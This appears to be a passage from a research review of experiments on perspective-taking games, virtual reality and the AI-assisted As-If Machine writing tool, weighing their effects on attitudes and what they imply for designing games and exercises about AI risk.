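The number of sessions also explains part of the gap. Games played over several sessions improved attitudes by 0.53 SD, compared with 0.30 SD for a single session. All the experiments with *Darfur is Dying*, *Against All Odds* and EnerCities used a single session of 20 minutes or less. That makes 0.30 SD the fairer starting point for them, and for most AI games, before allowing for what a text would have achieved. Games may overtake texts only after hours of play, or some weeks later, which none of these experiments could have detected.

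The effects of the health games also varied widely. The meta-analysis gives a prediction interval for attitudes of −0.42 to 1.43 SD, the range in which the effect of a new, similar game would probably fall. If effects follow a bell curve, about one new game in eight would do no better than its comparison, and might do worse. So a game about refugees could achieve nothing or work very well, even though the average effect is 0.50 SD.

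## SPENT and virtual reality: taking the part of a poor or homeless person

Playing a refugee did not reliably make people more willing to help refugees. The results of studies in which people play someone poor seem to conflict. One team concluded that a popular game about poverty could increase prejudice, while another found that it made players more aware of the circumstances that keep people poor. The dispute matters for games about AI because it is partly about whether letting players make choices, as every game does, misleads them about how much control real people have.

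### A month on $1,000

SPENT is a free online game that an advertising agency made in 2011 for Urban Ministries of Durham, a charity in North Carolina that helps people in poverty. The player is an unemployed single parent with $1,000 in the bank. After choosing a job and a place to live, the player has to get through 30 days without running out of money.

Most of the choices are between two bad options. If the car breaks down, a player who pays for the repair may be unable to afford the rent, while one who takes the bus may lose the job for being late too often. The game also gives facts about poverty, such as how many Americans work in low-wage jobs. A round takes about ten minutes and ends with a request for a $10 donation. The charity has petitioned members of Congress to play.

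### Does making choices lead players to blame the poor?

Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, expected SPENT to have two opposite effects. Experiencing the character's troubles should make players more sympathetic. But players also see their own decisions determine what happens, so they may conclude that poor people control what happens to them and are to blame for being poor. People who watch somebody else play should become more sympathetic without feeling that they control the outcome.

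In their first experiment, 227 American online workers played SPENT, watched a recording of someone else playing it, or played a game about protecting a town from natural disasters. Afterwards they answered questions about their feelings and opinions. These are the averages, adjusted for age, gender, income and political views:

| Measure | Disaster game | Played SPENT | Watched SPENT |
|---|---|---|---|
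| Empathic concern, such as compassion (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Belief that people control whether they are poor (1 to 6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Warmth towards poor people (1 to 50) | 32.4 | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| Support for policies against poverty (1 to 6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Participants who watched SPENT differed from the disaster-game group by more than chance would explain on all four measures, while those who played it did so only on empathic concern. Roussos and Dovidio therefore conclude that watching SPENT, but not playing it, improved attitudes towards the poor.

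On average, playing moved people in the same direction as watching on every measure, but only about half as far. On a 50-point scale, players were 2 points less warm towards the poor than watchers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that watching works, but it only weakly supports the idea that playing is less effective.

The researchers also excluded some participants in a way that favoured watching over playing. They left out everyone who saw one of the four recordings because it was much shorter than the others and had changed people's feelings and beliefs less, but they kept players whose own game had ended early.

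The explanation about control fits this experiment poorly. Players did feel more in control than watchers (3.42 against 2.53 on a six-point scale), but even their average was slightly below the midpoint. They also believed slightly less strongly than the disaster-game group that people control whether they are poor. The 45% of players who finished the month with money left should have been the most inclined to think that good choices are enough. Instead, they tended to be more sympathetic and more supportive of government help than those who went broke, although this could be due to chance. Roussos and Dovidio suggest that this is because the successful players spent longer learning about poverty.

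Their second experiment fits the explanation better. Forty-seven students at an elite American university answered questions about their belief in meritocracy, the idea that people get ahead through merit. At least a week later, they played either SPENT or *Garbage Dreams*, a game about people in Cairo who make a living by recycling the city's rubbish. Among students with little belief in meritocracy, SPENT players thought poverty was more controllable than *Garbage Dreams* players did (by 0.6 points on a five-point scale) and felt less warmth towards the poor (by 1.5 points on an 11-point scale). Students who believed strongly in meritocracy showed no clear difference, perhaps because they already thought that people control whether they are poor.

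This result depends on a small part of a group of 47, and Roussos and Dovidio say that a larger study should repeat it. They also warn that their meritocracy questionnaire was not very reliable. Nobody asked the students about the poor before they played, so *Garbage Dreams* may have made its players warmer toward the poor, rather than SPENT making its players colder. *Garbage Dreams* players also take the part of poor people, and they reported more empathic concern than the disaster-game players in the first experiment.

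### Months of blaming circumstances

Piff and Wiwad (2020) judged SPENT much more favourably. They asked separately about situational causes of poverty, such as misfortune, and dispositional causes, such as laziness. Somebody can believe in both, thinking that wages are too low and also that many poor people are lazy.

In the first experiment, 164 Canadian students played either SPENT or a computer version of Monopoly. SPENT players put more weight on situational causes of poverty, by 0.78 SD, and less on dispositional ones, by 0.42 SD. They were also less supportive of economic inequality, by 0.48 SD. Monopoly is a questionable comparison, though, because players win by getting rich while others go bankrupt, which might make inequality seem more acceptable.

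For a second experiment, the researchers published their predictions in advance and compared SPENT with no game at all. They tested 611 students, then surveyed them again a day later and once more after an average of five months:

| Difference between players and non-players | Immediately (611 people) | A day later (555) | About five months later (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More belief in situational causes | 0.50 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.45 SD |
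| Less support for inequality | 0.20 SD | 0.22 SD | 0.48 SD |
| More support for redistribution | 0.17 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.20 SD (could be chance) |

When the comparison group did not play Monopoly, the immediate effect of SPENT on support for inequality was less than half as large. SPENT players also no longer clearly differed from the comparison group in how much they blamed poor people for their poverty.

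The one-day result is solid because 91% of the students answered, but the five-month result is much weaker because only 18% did. It would also be odd for ten minutes of play to change opinions about inequality more after five months than on the day. With only 109 people, a difference had to be almost 0.4 SD to be statistically significant, so the result may be exaggerated, as may the 2015 result for *Darfur is Dying*.

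The researchers had not planned the last survey, so they had already told the students what the study was about. Of 110 students, 33 correctly picked the study's hypothesis from a list of six, though only three could recall it unprompted. The effect on support for inequality was 0.93 SD among those who picked correctly and 0.32 SD among the rest. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but a demand effect would produce such a gap.

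In *Why are the Poor Poor and Why Does it Matter?*, an article for a general audience, the team also writes that playing SPENT "motivated egalitarian behavior". However, their published results for the game are about opinions, and they measured behaviour in a separate experiment with 1,027 people and no game. Participants who wrote down three reasons why some people do not deserve to be poor gave 4.5 of their ten raffle tickets to a campaign for a higher minimum wage, compared with 3.9 for those who wrote three things about poor people in general. A writing exercise can therefore also prompt some generosity, without role-play.

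### More support for the policy, fewer signatures

In *Experiencing poverty in an online simulation*, a third team (Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and Raphael, 2019) gave 193 students at a Catholic university in the western United States two chances to act on what they had learned. Half the students played SPENT for 15 minutes. The rest played *Free Rice*, a quiz about landmarks, anatomy and flags in which correct answers earn rice for the hungry.

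SPENT players were afterwards more supportive of policies such as a higher minimum wage and paid sick leave. Their beliefs about the causes of poverty did not differ clearly from those of the quiz players. Each student had received ten one-dollar bills for taking part and could leave some of them for a charity without being watched. SPENT players gave slightly more, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

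The students could also sign an online petition for a higher minimum wage. Only 23% of SPENT players signed, compared with 41% of quiz players, even though SPENT players were more supportive of such policies.

Hernández-Ramos and colleagues think the game may have made political action seem pointless. SPENT shows how hard it is to escape poverty but offers no political way out. The only chance to act collectively is to speak up for a union, which gets the player fired. When the researchers asked some of the players how they would change the game so that people could escape poverty, 60% of those who had not signed the petition had no suggestion, compared with 23% of those who had signed. Another possible explanation is that SPENT players, who had a longer questionnaire to complete, were tired of forms by the time they saw the petition, which required a name, an email and a postal address.

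Either way, the result should worry anyone who makes a game in which the AI nearly always wins, because players could finish the game convinced that the danger is real and that writing to a politician would achieve nothing.

SPENT players also rated their own lives more highly afterwards than quiz players did. The researchers had expected this might happen, because people feel better off when they compare themselves with someone poorer. They had hoped this would make players more willing to help, but the happier players tended to show less empathy and to blame poor people more.

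### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Most of the three teams' participants were students, but those in Roussos and Dovidio's first experiment were 35 on average, and 27% of them were poor. Among the poor participants, SPENT players were 7 points warmer towards the poor than disaster-game players, on the 50-point scale. Among everyone else there was almost no difference. If this pattern is real, the game mainly improved poor people's opinion of people like themselves, which is not what its makers wanted. However, the game's effects on the two groups did not differ by quite enough to rule out chance, and the other teams' students, most of whom were financially comfortable, did change some of their opinions.

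The measures differed as well. Roussos and Dovidio asked mainly about blame, while Piff and Wiwad found their largest effect on beliefs about circumstances. When both kinds of question are set beside the results on policy, the four larger experiments look much more alike:

| Experiment | People | Compared with | Blaming poor people | Support for policies that help them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussos and Dovidio, first | 227 | Disaster game | Down 0.2 SD (could be chance) | Up 0.2 SD (could be chance) |
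| Piff and Wiwad, first | 164 | Monopoly | Down 0.4 SD | Up 0.15 SD (could be chance) |
| Piff and Wiwad, second | 611 | No game | Down 0.1 SD (could be chance) | Up 0.17 SD |
| Hernández-Ramos and colleagues | 193 | Quiz | No clear difference | Up 0.26 SD |

The teams asked about different policies, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, all four experiments are consistent with a gain of about 0.2 SD. Piff and Wiwad could detect a gain that small because they had 611 participants. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues could detect it with fewer because they had asked everyone the same questions beforehand and adjusted for the answers. Roussos and Dovidio had a smaller sample than Piff and Wiwad and made no such adjustment, so they would probably have missed it.

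None of these four experiments found that players as a group blamed poor people significantly more. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues call the idea that choices make players blame the poor "provocative but not supported by direct evidence", which still seems fair. The effect may exist among people who start out thinking that poverty is beyond anyone's control, but the only evidence for this comes from 47 students.

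A better test would take each person in a second group through the same events as one SPENT player, but without the choices. Steinemann, Iten and colleagues did this with their story about homelessness. Roussos and Dovidio similarly suggest a game in which players experience the hardships of poverty but cannot influence them.

SPENT may also avoid the problem because of its design. Players make choices constantly, but most go badly, so they learn that having choices doesn't put them in control. A game about poverty in which hard work always led to success might well teach players to blame the poor.

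None of the three teams compared SPENT with a leaflet containing the same facts. However, Hernández-Ramos and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ruggiero in which playing SPENT improved students' attitudes to homelessness and their motivation to learn about it more than reading about it did. A recording of someone playing may have the same advantage, since it did at least as well as the game in Roussos and Dovidio's experiment. Charities that already have SPENT therefore have good reason to keep using it, but those with only a recording may not need the game.

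### Becoming homeless in virtual reality

Virtual reality (VR) should offer the best conditions for taking the part of another person, because a headset replaces everything the participant can see. Researchers at Stanford University made *Becoming Homeless*, a seven-minute VR experience in which a narrator guides the participant through losing a home, starting with an eviction notice. According to Stanford News (2018), more than 560 people aged 15 to 88 took part in two studies, each lasting two months.

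*Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) first compared VR with a traditional perspective-taking task, which needs no headset. There were 117 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Virtual Reality Can Increase Empathy for the Homeless*. Over eight weeks, both groups reported similar empathy for homeless people, but the VR group had more positive attitudes towards them for longer, and more of its members signed a petition supporting the homeless.

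The second study added a version on an ordinary computer screen and a group that received only facts about homelessness. People who took a homeless person's perspective in any form reported more empathy than those who received only facts. Herrera and colleagues found no difference in reported empathy between the headset, the screen and the traditional task. VR did better only on a petition for affordable housing, which 85% of VR users signed, compared with 66% of screen users, according to Inverse.

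So VR seems to have changed what people did without changing how much empathy they said they felt. It may have affected them in a way that the questionnaires didn't measure. Or people may have enjoyed an impressive demonstration and signed as a small favour to its makers. Signing takes little effort, and most people signed in the less immersive version too. A private donation, like the one in the SPENT experiment, would be harder to explain as a favour to the researchers.

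*The enemy's gaze*, a study of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, also found that taking another's perspective increased empathy and that VR did not add to it. Participants who took the other side's perspective in VR reported an average empathy of 4.76 towards the Palestinians in a scene, compared with 4.93 for those who did so without VR and 3.84 for a control group. However, the VR group gave the highest average support for compensation (5.31, against 4.71 without VR and 4.34 in the control group).

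### Feeling for someone and understanding them

Psychologists distinguish emotional empathy, which is feeling for someone, from cognitive empathy, which is working out what that person thinks and feels. An experience can increase one without increasing the other. For example, someone may cry over a homeless character and still not understand why a real homeless person turns down a place in a shelter.

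A 2021 meta-analysis by Martingano, Herrera and Konrath pooled 43 studies and found that VR increased emotional empathy but not cognitive empathy. It also found that VR worked no better than cheaper methods, such as reading about other people and imagining their experiences.

van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, seem to contradict this. Their 180 participants spent time in VR living through a day in the life of a fellow student, a day in the life of someone else, or a neutral activity. They then played games for real stakes with a partner. VR made them more inclined to take their partner's perspective, but only if the partner was the person whose day they had experienced.

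However, Eyal, Steffel and Epley's experiments showed that people can be inclined to take someone's perspective and still get it wrong. The SPENT experiments did not test accuracy. Researchers could test it by asking parents on low wages what worries them most at the end of the month, then asking players to predict the answers.

*Disrupting the "empathy machine"*, a critique of VR as a tool for social causes, contrasts imagining another person's situation with imagining how you would feel in it. The first tends to produce empathy and a wish to help. The second can also produce distress, and with it a more selfish motive to help. A game in which "you" lose your job and home invites players to imagine themselves in that situation. They may learn how they would feel about being poor for ten minutes, but they would be wrong to assume that someone who has been poor for years feels the same.

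### What players learn from playing a lab head or an AI

Most of the main roles in AI exercises are presidents and chief executives, who have far more control over events than the parent in SPENT but less than the players who take their parts. A player who runs an AI company can halt a dangerous project by saying so, but a real chief executive might have to persuade the board, reassure investors and keep researchers from leaving for a rival that has not stopped. A player who finds it easy to pause may conclude that the danger persists only because the people in charge are reckless.

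The opposite mistake is just as possible. SPENT teaches players to explain a person's behaviour by their circumstances, which is reasonable for a parent who cannot pay for a car repair. A game that puts an AI company under constant pressure from rivals could also teach players to excuse its chief executive. But a wealthy executive has many options that the parent lacks, such as publishing test results, supporting regulation or resigning. If the designer leaves these options out, the race between AI companies will seem harder to avoid than it is.

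Organisers could reduce both errors by having other people play the board and the staff, who could refuse an order or threaten to leave. They could also ask players, before and after the game, how much the head of a leading AI company could slow the race by acting alone. Nobody knows the exact answer, but people who have worked in such companies could say which answers are unrealistic.

Playing a rival may not improve relations or make cooperation easier either. *Disrupting the “empathy machine”* cites research in which people became less empathetic towards competitors after taking their perspective. An American official who plays China in a simulated AI race might come away understanding its options better but trusting its intentions less. The exercise could still be useful for planning.

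A player who takes the part of the AI, as Steven Adler did, can only imagine what a person would do with the AI's powers and goals. This is a good way to find weaknesses in human defences, because a plan that works for a person could also work for a machine. But it teaches little about what an AI would want or whether it would feel anything, since the feelings in the game are the player's own.

### Whose perspective does extinction offer?

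SPENT and *Becoming Homeless* are meant to make comfortable people care about others who are worse off. Extinction would kill the comfortable people too, so players who take the part of a victim are imagining their own deaths or their families', which may frighten them without making them more sympathetic to anyone. People who want to survive already have a selfish reason to prevent extinction. Those who do nothing may doubt that the danger is real or that they can affect it, and feeling sorry for a victim would not resolve either doubt.

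Extinction would harm the people who would have lived later, whom players might otherwise ignore. Some philosophers consider the loss of all future generations the worst part of an extinction, but a person who will never exist has no experiences for a player to share. A designer could instead create a child character who lives a century from now in a world that survived. Players might come to care about that child, but van Loon and colleagues' results suggest that this may not make them think more about anyone else, let alone billions of people who do not exist yet.

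Perspective-taking may be more useful for understanding the people who could prevent a catastrophe than for sympathising with its victims. A player could take the part of a safety tester who finds a serious fault a week before a model's release, or of the civil servant who receives the tester's report. People do these jobs now, so a designer can interview them about what they can and cannot do, and check after the game whether players understood this.

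## The As-If Machine: writing oneself into a future crisis

The As-If Machine, a web tool from the University of Michigan, has people write about themselves, whereas everyone who plays SPENT takes the part of the same unemployed parent. AI agents start a story in which a policy failure disrupts the participant's own life, and the participant continues it with the AI's help. According to a university article about the project, also titled *The As-If Machine*, the team hoped to make long-term risks feel concrete and to increase empathy for marginalised groups. The paper *The As-If Machine*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues, reports two experiments that test only the first of these aims, and neither experiment is about AI risk.

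### Five days without satellites

In one scenario, hackers disable a satellite network. Participants first say where they live, which service they rely on most (such as GPS or card payments), how much cash they would have, and whom they would most need to reach if the phones failed.

Suppose a woman in a Florida suburb relies on card payments, has almost no cash, and would need to ask her husband to pick up the children. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, work from her answers. The first writes an opening, perhaps about a supermarket's card reader rejecting her card. The second predicts how the attack would affect her over the next few days, and the third turns the opening and the predictions into a plot. She sees only the opening, then writes for seven minutes. Whenever she pauses mid-sentence, the fourth agent uses the hidden plot to suggest a few words, which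 she can accept or ignore.

Participants in the two experiments accepted about one in six of the AI's suggestions. The AI mostly supplied settings and events, while participants supplied thoughts and feelings. This was deliberate, because early testers had objected when the AI finished a sentence such as "I was..." with an emotion they didn't feel.

Participants have less control than they may think. The agents' instructions require the story to end with the crisis still going on and "no fix, no rescue, no hopeful pivot". One participant complained that the suggestions kept returning to the problem when they wanted to solve it. As in SPENT, people make choices but can't escape their situation. Feeling in control of the story was also almost unrelated to how people felt about the issue afterwards, which fits poorly with the idea that interactive media persuade by letting people act.

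### Two experiments, each with two controls

The first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about science funding. Some participants used the tool to write about needing a specialist and learning that the first appointment was 14 months away because the government had cut a grant for training doctors. The second experiment, with 894 people, used the satellite attack. In both, the researchers randomly assigned people to write about the crisis with the tool, read an expert's story on the same issue, or use the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

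Each control makes up for a weakness in the other. People who wrote about a celebrity also spent several minutes writing with an AI, so the novelty of that can't explain why the main group differed from them. People who read the expert's story wrote nothing, but they could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear, so comparing the main group with them helps rule out a demand effect.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how close the risk felt and about policy, such as how much to spend on it. The table shows how much higher the main group scored:

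| | Compared with reading a story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 SD | 0.80 SD |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD (could be chance) |
| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 SD | 0.67 SD |

The two experiments found nearly identical effects on closeness but different effects on attitudes. People who wrote about the satellite attack rated the issue's importance to them at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for story readers and 69 for people who wrote about something unrelated. On science funding, people who used the tool scored only slightly higher than those who wrote about a celebrity. Story readers scored slightly lower than the celebrity group, which accounts for part of the tool's small lead over the story.

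### Was the story a fair rival?

The story about science funding was not a strictly informative control, because its content was different. It described a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, so it was about a success and about somebody else. One of the two closeness questions asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally. The main group had just spent six minutes imagining that, so their higher scores partly confirm that they had done the task.

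The satellite experiment is a fairer comparison because its story came from a NATO workshop and also described how an attack on satellites would disrupt everyday life. Its 0.38 SD is therefore better evidence than the 0.36 SD from the other comparison.

Even so, the tool differed from the story in that it was personal, participants wrote part of it, and it had a different plot. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test these features separately. They could do so by giving each finished story to another person to read, as Steinemann, Iten and colleagues did with their story about homelessness, and by giving some writers an opening that isn't based on their answers.

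The quality of the comparison story also matters. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the emotional effect of the cancer story at 4.6, while people who wrote about their own delayed treatment rated theirs at 4.0. In the other experiment, readers rated the NATO scenario at 3.7, and people who wrote about the attack rated theirs at 4.1. A well-told story about a stranger can evidently be more moving than one's own story written with an AI. The tool's advantage over the story in changing attitudes differed between the two experiments, and Ashkinaze and colleagues estimate that emotional effect accounts for about a fifth of that difference.

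### Why closeness didn't always change attitudes

Ashkinaze and colleagues think that people had already made up their minds about science funding. About 30 times as many American news stories had mentioned "science funding" as "satellite cybersecurity" or "space cybersecurity" over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's attitudes to science funding better than their attitudes to satellite cybersecurity. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers also changed the questions between the experiments. One of the two attitude questions about science asked how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future shortage of doctors gives people little reason to change their answer. The satellite questions asked about spending and voting, which the satellite story bears on more directly.

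The tool's advantage over the story was larger among people less familiar with science funding. Among those who rated their familiarity at 1 or 2 out of 7, the tool beat the story by 0.55 SD on closeness and 0.32 SD on attitudes. Among everyone else, it beat the story by 0.16 SD on closeness and not at all on attitudes. The satellite experiment showed a similar but weaker pattern, which was statistically clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing. Newcomers also shifted most at Kestin and Soares's Harvard event. AI is constantly in the news, so views about it may now be as hard to shift as views about science funding.

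The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect on attitudes ran through closeness. For science funding, compared with unrelated writing, the estimates add up like this:

0.33 SD (through closeness) − 0.23 SD (by other routes) = 0.10 SD (total)

Taken literally, the analysis means that the tool made people more supportive by bringing the risk closer and less supportive in some other way. That is possible, since about 13% of the substantive complaints were that participants had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. But the analysis may overestimate the effect of closeness. The researchers didn't randomly assign closeness (the same was true of appreciation in the *Darfur is Dying* experiment), and they measured it at the same time as attitudes, so people who decided that an issue mattered may then have said that it felt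 relevant to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not prove causation.

Research on climate change gives a further reason for doubt. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026), in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action*, pooled results from surveys and experiments. In the 40 surveys, people to whom climate change felt distant took less action (a correlation of −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). In the 34 experiments, which tried to make climate change feel closer and involved 57,855 people, the average effect on action was close to zero (0.03). The effects were larger in experiments that reduced several kinds of distance at once, as the As-If Machine arguably does.

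*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared 11 interventions. One that made climate change feel closer did the most to convince people that it threatens society. The theory behind such interventions, that people think about distant events more abstractly, has weaker support. *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people, and the largest effect in the predicted direction was 0.08 SD. The original version of that experiment had found 0.92 SD. This weakens the usual explanation for the As-If Machine's results, but not the results themselves.

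### Would an argument do as well?

A designer who wants to change minds with AI could skip the story and have a chatbot argue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Compared with a conversation about autumn, one openly persuasive conversation moved people 0.36 SD away from their original view, enough to shift support for a specific payment by 21 percentage points. The As-If Machine's effects on attitudes, compared with unrelated writing, were 0.10 and 0.67 SD, one smaller than 0.36 and one larger. The subjects and questions were different, so the experiments can't show which method is stronger, but they give no reason to assume that a personal story persuades better than a plain argument.

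Velez and colleagues also had a chatbot slip in arguments against people's views whenever a conversation allowed it. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by only 0.034 SD, or 1 percentage point. For four in ten people, the subject never came up. For the rest, it came up in only a few conversations, where the sentences naming it typically totalled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation. The As-If Machine has a similar weakness outside an experiment, because its participants were paid to write, and few people will spend seven minutes imagining a disaster without pay.

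Personalisation may not be the most valuable part of the tool either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. Telling the AI about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Telling it to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points, and a conversation had an effect 3 to 4 points larger than a written message. However, the As-If Machine adapts events to the person rather than arguments, and that kind of personalisation may matter more.

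Other results are mixed. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research by Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than general ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals meant for a different kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. The As-If Machine can also misjudge the person it is addressing, as when it suggested that one participant phone an aunt who had died.

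Nobody knows how long the tool's effects last, because Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions only immediately afterward. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the satellite story's effect faded at the same rate, its 0.54 SD lead over the expert's story would shrink to about 0.2 SD.

### Making any scenario feel close

To show how researchers can set up a new scenario, Ashkinaze and colleagues include a complete example in which gravity stops working. They didn't test it on anyone, but the tool would let a participant write a vivid account of life without gravity. *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* cites experiments in which people who imagined a hypothetical event came to think it more likely. If the As-If Machine has the same effect, it would raise people's estimates of a risk without giving them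 any evidence.

Even a scenario about a real problem can contain false details. In the instructions for the science-funding story, a hospital employee explains that the hospital used to train 20 specialists a year, can now train only 12, and that waiting times have tripled. If specialists work for 30 years, about 600 of the programme's graduates would be working at any time, and the first class of 12 would reduce that to 592, a fall of just over 1%. Waits can grow faster than that when clinics are already full, but a sudden tripling is hard to believe. Some participants rejected the 14-month wait as unrealistic, but others said it was what made the story effective.

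Ashkinaze and colleagues recognise that somebody could use the tool to make an invented risk feel personal. They think it is less dangerous than AI-written propaganda because participants write their own stories and can refuse any suggestion. Their data make this safeguard look weak. People who accepted few suggestions felt as close to the issue as those who accepted many, presumably because the scenario had already fixed the facts. The players of the tipping-point game likewise seem to have absorbed odds they had no part in choosing.

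AI can also persuade people of falsehoods about as well as it can persuade them of truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 1,092 people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. When the AI argued against the theory, belief fell by 12 points out of 100, and when it argued in favour, belief rose by 14. In later experiments with a standard model, telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the rise from 12 points to 5 and hardly weakened its arguments against conspiracies. That instruction would work much better for a story about satellites than for one about a superhuman AI, because engineers know what depends on satellites, while nobody can check what a superhuman AI would do.

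### What a version about AI could teach

The questions about closeness would also work badly for extinction. They measure whether people can imagine a risk's effects and see how it would touch their lives, not how likely they think it is. Many participants hadn't known that card payments depend on satellites, so they could learn something new from the satellite story. But people already know that extinction by AI would affect them, and a vivid story about their last week gives doubters no reason to think it more likely. Implausibility was already the most common complaint about the satellite story, which one participant called "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

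The tool seems better suited to showing how much people depend on AI before anything goes wrong. About a third of the substantive positive comments on the satellite story were about a dependency or weakness the commenter had noticed, such as never carrying cash. A similar story could follow a participant through the days after the government shuts down a widely used AI system that their bank, doctor's surgery and employer all turn out to rely on. Participants could check most of this against their own lives. They would also learn why a government might hesitate to switch off a dangerous AI, without having to accept any claim about the AI's goals.
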